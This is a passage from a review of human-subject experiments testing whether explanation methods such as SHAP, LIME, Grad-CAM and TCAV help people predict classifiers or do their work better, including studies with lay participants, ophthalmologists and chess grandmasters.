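People might learn how a model behaves from SHAP scores, especially after seeing several examples, even if the scores guarantee nothing about what happens when a feature changes. Researchers can test this by showing someone a few of the model's predictions with explanations, then asking what the model will output for an input they haven't seen.

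### Why prediction is a stricter test

Many researchers ask people whether an explanation is clear. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which adds generated text to SHAP plots, relies on "perceived understandability", a person's own judgement of how well they understand an explanation. This rating doesn't test whether they can predict the model. For example, someone may find the plot perfectly clear and conclude from the clerk's score of +0.4 for weekly hours that longer hours would raise the output further. To test that conclusion, researchers can ask them to predict the output for the same clerk at 60 hours, then run the model and compare.

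It is easy to design a prediction test that people can pass without understanding the model. If they see an explanation of the input they are being tested on, it may reveal the answer, because LIME's explanations often include the model's predicted probability. People can also rely on their own knowledge of the subject. If a classifier identifies wolves correctly 90% of the time, anyone who can recognise a wolf will usually predict its answer.

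*MorphoSHAP* (2026) calls a looser test "forward simulation". In it, 43 people named the object in a picture masked according to an explanation. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP's masks and 91.7% with Grad-CAM's. An answer counted as correct if it named the object, whether or not it matched the network's output, so a mask that uncovered the object would do well even if the network had used something else. People chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although they were slightly more accurate with Grad-CAM.

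### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They used one network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy, and another that classified people in the Adult dataset by income with 83% accuracy.

In the forward test, people first studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back. Next they studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

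In both tests, people had to predict the model's output for an input without seeing an explanation for that input. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, and half of the edits changed its prediction. Someone who always gave the true label, or always assumed that an edit made no difference, would therefore be right only half the time.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After some exclusions and repeat sessions, they gave 2,166 responses from 39 tests. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for tabular data. The table shows the change in their accuracy after seeing explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

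| Explanation | What people saw | Reviews | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Up to five features with their weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the prediction rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | A similar example, and the features behind the resemblance | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that ends by reversing the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
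| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on tables clearly improved people's predictions. The true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and it may be due to chance. If no explanation had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still give a result this extreme about 13% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that LIME works better on tables than on text, because the 10-point difference between the two results is within the margin of error.

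When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototype explanations improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6, but didn't improve forward predictions. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some participants also said that in the forward test they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

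One of the edited reviews shows how LIME can fail. The original called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME's explanation of the original listed all three changed words, but gave every word a weight smaller than 0.04. LIME's formula started from 0.91 before counting any words, so a reader had no reason to expect the prediction to change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw explanations.

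The participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite explanations got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, although the composite ones barely changed accuracy on tables. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. These intervals allow for a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict the model.

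### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on saliency maps. They criticised Hase and Bansal for always testing people before showing them explanations, since practice alone could improve the second set of predictions. The criticism is fair, but practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's gain on tables, because the other four explanations were tested the same way and produced gains of at most 5.3 points.

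Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one condition. The main results come from the 723 who passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, except in one group, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps, and could look back at the studied pictures as they did so. One group's maps came from a program that didn't use the network and showed the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye.

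The first task used a network trained on photos of wolves and huskies with telltale backgrounds, similar to the one in the original LIME study. The second used a network that distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used an ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the predictions people saw were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

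| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
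| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict the husky classifier's outputs. This experiment is better evidence than the 2016 husky study that an explanation can reveal a background shortcut, because it had a proper control group and people had to apply what they had learned. Grad-CAM may have helped most because its coarse maps make a large patch of snow easy to see.

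On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. Finer maps may suit leaves because the useful details, such as veins and leaf edges, were probably small. But five of the six methods were within three points of one another, so ranking them would be unwise.

None of the maps helped people in the fox task. Colin and colleagues first tested whether faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, could explain why. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and in the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods included some with the best scores. Six methods and two informative tasks are too few to rule out a modest link, but the results show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything from a map.

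They also tested whether some maps were too complicated, measuring complexity by the size of each map as a compressed JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps were not unusually complex.

The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map might highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without showing what about them mattered to the network. The correlation was strong, but it comes largely from differences between three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The husky classifier followed one simple rule, whereas the fox classifier may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures, whatever explanation they saw.

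### What people read into a SHAP plot

Neither experiment included SHAP. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested the related ability to tell which questions a SHAP plot answers. The researchers trained a network to score applications for a higher credit card limit, using six features. A group of 54 people studied SHAP plots for two applicants and a short note explaining them, then answered ten questions about two new applicants and their plots.

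The plots contained the answers to four of the questions, which asked which two features mattered most and whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered the score. People got 67.6% of these right. The other six asked what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a certain score, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. People chose the correct response to these, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 28.7% of the time.

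Some of them may have assumed that every question had an answer. But interviews with nine other people suggest that the misunderstanding is real. Four of them thought the sign and size of a feature's SHAP value showed how changing the feature would affect the prediction. One reasoned that three features had negative SHAP values, so they must be too low and should go up. The impossibility theorem shows why this inference is unsafe. Günther and colleagues also point out that patients of similar age may not have similar SHAP values for age, although it is natural to assume they will.

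Xuan and colleagues also tested a chatbot that told people when a plot couldn't answer their question. In a test without the chatbot, people who had used it recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. The figure was 65.7% for a second group, whose chatbot had also shown them a different explanation that did answer the question. This second group also got more of the answerable questions right than people who had only the plots, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often. But they spent longer on the study, which may account for part of the improvement.

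The design of a plot also affects how well people read it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people seven loan decisions in one of six formats. LIME's format had the highest average comprehension score (41.2), followed by SHAP's waterfall plot (39.7) and force plot (38.7). The researchers standardised the contribution values across formats, so LIME's small lead comes from its layout, not its algorithm. Participants found SHAP's use of red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones counterintuitive.

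These scores measure how well people read a plot, not how well they predict the model. Participants had to identify the model's decision, the most important feature, and which features pushed towards yes or no. Plots of how the output changes as one feature varies scored only 23.9, but they directly show what happens when a feature increases. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people wrongly tried to infer this from SHAP plots.

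People were poor judges of their own understanding, with a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did. Trust was an even worse guide to understanding. The model was biased, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set, and people who understood it better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the bias. In a follow-up experiment, a more complicated display of the same model made people slightly less likely to notice the bias and slightly more trusting.

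*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Shapley explanations that compares analysts' accuracy, confidence and speed with and without an explanation, and separately records how clear they find the explanations. The study can therefore detect when an explanation increases confidence without improving decisions.

### Tests of concept explanations

There is less evidence on whether concept explanations help people predict a model. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model's predictions. People who saw either concept explanations or examples of changed inputs did no better than people who saw no explanation.

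Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match concepts found by ConEx and two older automatic methods, ACE and MCD. Each person saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose up to three of five candidates as the best match. They were right 72.1% of the time for ConEx, 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD. Here too, people's impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy, since they called MCD's concepts recognisable at least as often as ACE's but matched them much less accurately.

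The study shows that people can recognise many of ConEx's concepts, but participants didn't have to predict the network's output. The matching task also differed from using TCAV, because it didn't involve TCAV scores and a TCAV user already knows what "striped" means. It remains untested whether a score of 0.9 for "striped" helps that user predict how the network will classify a new picture.

An experiment with chess grandmasters comes closer to testing prediction. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. They compared its activations along the sequence of moves it preferred with those along a worse one, and looked for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

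$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations of the preferred and worse sequences at step $t$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

The researchers discarded the 97.6% of concepts that they could not teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero through example positions. They also removed concepts that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's. Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint of the study gives their scores.

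| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 afterwards. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's own move, so the experiment resembles a forward simulation test with experts. Sometimes a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

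It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts, because the puzzles varied in difficulty and no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions for comparison. The grandmasters might have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers did run such a comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. The grandmasters also failed to learn in some cases. For one concept, about gaining space at the cost of material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a later one.

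Like TCAV, the method treats a concept as a direction in a network's activations. But no person defined these concepts with example pictures, and the grandmasters learned from positions and moves rather than scores. The results suggest that experts can learn from well-chosen examples of a concept, but don't show that TCAV scores help people.

### No comparison of all four methods

None of these experiments compares LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and TCAV on the same prediction task. LIME's 11-point gain on tabular data and Grad-CAM's 21-point advantage on huskies come from experiments with different people, models and questions, so we can't use them to tell which method is better. The caption experiment included both TCAV and saliency maps, but people judged only the saliency maps.

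Researchers could use the husky task to compare all four methods. One group could study LIME's patches, another SHAP's, a third the saliency maps and a fourth the TCAV scores. Everyone would then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs. Choosing the concepts for TCAV would be difficult, because including "snow" would give that group a large hint.

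## Do explanations improve people's work? A review of 68 saliency studies, and what users prefer

Few people need to predict a model for its own sake. A doctor wants the right diagnosis, and a developer wants to know whether the model has a fault. An explanation might make the model easier to predict without helping with either job, or the reverse. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) collects the experiments that measured the effects of saliency maps on people's work.

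### Which studies counted

Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and then followed up citations. She included studies that used real saliency maps from real neural networks that classify images or do something similar, such as answer questions about a picture. The studies also had to measure people's performance, such as how often they were right or how long they took. She left out studies that only asked whether people trusted or liked the maps, and all studies of text and tables. She included concept explanations such as TCAV only where a study compared them with saliency maps.

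Müller found 68 studies in 52 publications. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of the studies, SmoothGrad in 20.6%, Integrated Gradients in 14.7% and LIME in 10.3%. At least 61.8% tested lay people, mostly recruited online, while only 8.8% tested experts in the subject of the pictures and 5.9% tested AI experts. She set no minimum quality standard, and only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed.

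### How one study can count three times

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Maps had some benefit in 26 of these (55.3%), some harmful effect in 14 (29.8%), and no effect on at least one measure or condition in 33 (70.2%). The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several results. For example, a study counts in all three groups if maps help people with hard pictures, mislead them on easy ones and make no difference to their speed.

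The percentages don't measure how much maps help, because a two-point gain in one condition out of six counts as much as Grad-CAM's 21-point gain in the husky task. Some of the 33 studies may also have had too few participants to detect a real effect, and studies with many conditions have more chances to produce every kind of result. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, and most of her review is about what the successful experiments had in common.

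### Checking the model or judging the picture

Whether saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. Müller separates tasks about the model, such as spotting that it relies on the background, from tasks about the picture, such as naming the bird in it.

The most consistent evidence of benefit is for finding a model's faults. Eight of the reviewed publications support it, including interviews in which professional developers described using maps to spot a model attending to things it shouldn't and to test ideas about what it relies on. Some of this evidence is weaker than it may appear, since the original husky study had no control group, and testers in the work by Adebayo and colleagues hesitated over faulty networks more often than they rejected them. Maps can also lead people to end a search early. In one of the interview studies, developers who had found an apparent fault in a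 few examples tended to stop looking for others.

Saliency maps did not help people understand why a network confuses two similar classes, as in the fox task of Colin and colleagues. Müller's explanation is that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. That is enough to reveal that a network relies on a patch of snow, but not to explain why it confuses similar foxes.

The results were much poorer for tasks that involved judging pictures. Saliency maps didn't help people estimate the age of a face, presumably because people already know to look at the wrinkles and the hard part is turning them into a number. The maps didn't make experts more accurate at identifying mines in sonar images, and they usually didn't help doctors with medical images. Two experiments reported that maps helped people name objects, but they compared the maps with random guessing or with randomly chosen pieces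 of the picture, which are easy to beat.

Teaching was an exception. In two studies, people who saw saliency maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. The maps probably helped because the learners didn't yet know where to look.

The effect of the maps also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, maps tended to help when its prediction was wrong, because a strange map can alert people to an error. In tasks about the picture, maps helped only when the prediction was right, and could lead people to agree with a wrong one.

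### Agreeing with a wrong label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, measured this directly. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Before each question, people read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of the class. Some photographs came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and others from its 120 dog breeds, which most people know far less well.

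One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best preserve the network's score for the class. A fourth saw maps from a program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph. The researchers had tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

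The table gives the percentage of right and wrong labels that people accepted for ordinary photographs, half of which the network had labelled wrongly.

| What people saw | ImageNet, right labels | ImageNet, wrong labels | Dogs, right labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
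| Map made without the classifier | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Similar training pictures | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

With Extremal Perturbation maps, people accepted more of the right labels for dogs but even more of the wrong ones, so the maps didn't help them tell the two apart. Training pictures had the same effect for dogs, probably because they often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one. On ImageNet, where people could see that a bird had the wrong colours, the training pictures helped them reject wrong labels.

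Whether extra agreement does harm depends on how often the model is right. If it is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right labels and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then their accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

With the dog figures and a model that is right half the time ($p = 0.5$), people are right 58.4% of the time without a map and 55.8% with Extremal Perturbation. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right 71.8% of the time without the map and 74.4% with it, and the map would look helpful. They would do equally well with and without it if the model were right about 70% of the time. So if people follow a model more often after seeing its explanations, their work hasn't necessarily improved, and if it has, they haven't necessarily become better at catching the model's mistakes.

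The study's main results differ for the same reason. The full test also included pictures altered to fool the network, so two-thirds of its labels were wrong. On ImageNet, average accuracy was 72.4% without a map, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar pictures. On dogs, it was 61.7% without a map, 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation and 57.2% with similar pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues then estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs with the usual mix of right and wrong labels, where most labels are right. For ImageNet, a rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence scores reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%.

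Much of this apparent benefit of heatmaps seems to come from easy pictures that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. People accepted 92.2% of these labels without a map, 98.0% with Grad-CAM, and 95.7% with the map made without the classifier. More than half of the gain therefore appeared even when the map contained no information about the network's decision. Each percentage comes from only about 100 answers, so the exact share is uncertain.

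When the dog pictures were in their natural proportions, people shown heatmaps did worse than the simple rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. Only people shown similar pictures did better than the rule, at 82.9%.

Knowing how the methods work may not help much. When 11 machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are tiny, but the result gives no sign that expertise makes Grad-CAM more useful for this task.

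Earlier experiments with text and tables had more encouraging results. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which highlighted features helped people sort books into categories, detect fake reviews, and predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, led the surgery study. In another text study, however, explanations improved results mainly by making people accept more of the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

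### Ten eye doctors

Doctors know far more about medical images than lay people know about dog breeds, so they might be better at ignoring a bad suggestion. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested ten ophthalmologists on 1,796 photographs of the retina from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The doctors graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale without help, with a chart of the model's scores for the five grades, or with the chart and a heatmap from Integrated Gradients. The researchers compared the doctors' grades with those agreed by specialists.

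The table converts the average results into numbers of patients. "Ill" means having moderate or worse disease, and a false alarm is a patient whom a doctor graded as ill but who had milder disease or none.

| Help | Found, per 1,000 ill patients | False alarms, per 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 794 | 34 |
| Model's scores | 875 | 39 |
| Model's scores and heatmap | 887 | 45 |

Most of the benefit came from the scores. Adding the heatmap helped find another 12 of every 1,000 ill patients, but the 95% confidence interval without the heatmap (851 to 899) lies entirely within the interval with it (849 to 925). In a screening programme where one patient in ten is ill, the average figures would mean about one more ill patient found and about five more false alarms per 1,000 people screened. That might still be worthwhile, because untreated disease can cause blindness and a false alarm usually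 leads to another examination.

Doctors who had both scores and heatmaps graded patients with the disease more accurately, but patients without it less accurately. This may be because a heatmap usually highlights something even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake the highlighted area for a sign of disease. Müller counts this result among the clearest examples of maps misleading experts.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), a second summary of the experiment, is more favourable to heatmaps. It covers nine doctors and 1,804 images. For patients with the disease, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the scores, and 61.5% with both the scores and the heatmap. The model alone was right 57.5% of the time. The margins of error are about 5.5 points, so the heatmap's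 extra 4.6 points could be partly due to chance.

Taly and colleagues also report that the heatmaps helped with poor photographs, with diseased eyes about which the model was uncertain, and with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. A heatmap ought to help with a sign like a scar, because it is in a particular place and a doctor will recognise it once they look there. For most patients, though, the heatmap was no more effective than the scores alone, according to both summaries.

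The scores can also help when the model's first choice is wrong. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe a photograph of moderate disease that two of three unaided doctors graded as healthy. The model also scored "no disease" highest, but gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw its scores, without a heatmap, chose the right grade. Accepting the model's first choice would have led them to the wrong grade, so the scores probably prompted them to look again.

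Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident and slower. They got faster with practice, most of all with heatmaps, so some of the extra time may disappear in regular use.

Results from other specialties are mixed. In one study that Müller reviewed, heatmaps alone did not improve diagnoses, but showing them with the model's predictions and scores did, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed. In another study, on broken bones, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The level of detail made no difference for less experienced radiologists, but they did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to mark the presence and absence of a fracture.

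### Does it matter which map people see?

Müller concludes that the choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect, though her counts are less clear. Of the 38 studies that used more than one kind of map, 18 found differences in performance, 9 found none, and the rest didn't compare them. But differences were most common in experiments where people saw only the highlighted pieces of a picture and had to name the object. This tests whether the pieces are recognisable, and few people use saliency maps that way. In other tasks, the results were inconsistent.

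Even distorting the maps often made little difference. People estimating ages, for example, did about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. Müller suggests that the quality of a map can't matter if the task doesn't require it, and this seems to be the best explanation for many of the null results. In one study, well-placed maps were a disadvantage, because people agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

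The choice of map mattered more in a later experiment. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 graduates in information technology maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the network classified photographs of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

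| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | Wrong judgements about single photographs | Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 3.98 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 3.91 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 3.87 |

Grad-CAM's users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups did. They also made significantly fewer wrong judgements than LIME's users, but the difference from Guided Backpropagation's users could be due to chance. These advantages were small, and no group worked without maps, so possibly none of the three methods helped. Users' satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods, so asking about them would not have revealed which maps worked better.

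The usual formal measures would also have been a poor guide. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven, including the deletion test, although its maps can stay the same when the network's last layer is randomized. Kares and colleagues also found that people sometimes did better on classes whose maps had better scores, but on several measures better scores went with worse estimates. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a map matched a box drawn around the object and whether people judged the label correctly, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

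### What people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 people recruited online to compare six kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, a variant of Grad-CAM, Anchor's rules, and examples from the training data that the network treated as similar to the input. Each question showed an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and people chose the better one. The researchers collected 4,970 answers about photographs, tweets, spoken words and recordings of heartbeats.

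People strongly preferred examples for everything except text. For photographs, they chose examples in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them, compared with 84.8% for heartbeats and 70.9% for spoken words. For tweets, they chose LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of the comparisons that included LIME. This makes sense, because anyone can read the word "love" in a tweet and see why it counts as positive, but few people know what a bright section of a heartbeat recording means.

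The researchers had written the software for the winning method, but they also tuned the others, and the margins are too large for this to fully account for the result. A more serious limitation is that nobody had to use the explanations to do a task. Similar examples show what the network associates with a picture, but not which part of the picture it used. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, three more pictures of ships on water will seem to explain its prediction very well without revealing that it relied on the water.

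In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, showing people similar pictures gave the best results on ImageNet and some of the worst on dogs. The popularity of examples therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they will help with a particular task.

In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 graduate students also gave only their opinions of saliency maps. Each rated 60 maps from three differently trained versions of a network, without knowing which version had produced which map. Besides trust, they scored whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. This information score averaged 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training, and 3.33 for adversarial training with blurred activations. When students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from adversarial training with blurred activations as the easiest to understand, and 15% chose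 the one from ordinary training. They said the maps they preferred had less noise and matched the object better.

These are reasons for finding a map plausible, but the students could not check whether the network had used the object. They also could not tell from the maps that the network behind the best-rated ones was less accurate on normal pictures and far more accurate on pictures altered to fool it. On altered pictures of clothing, it was right 66.8% of the time, against 9.5% for the ordinary network.
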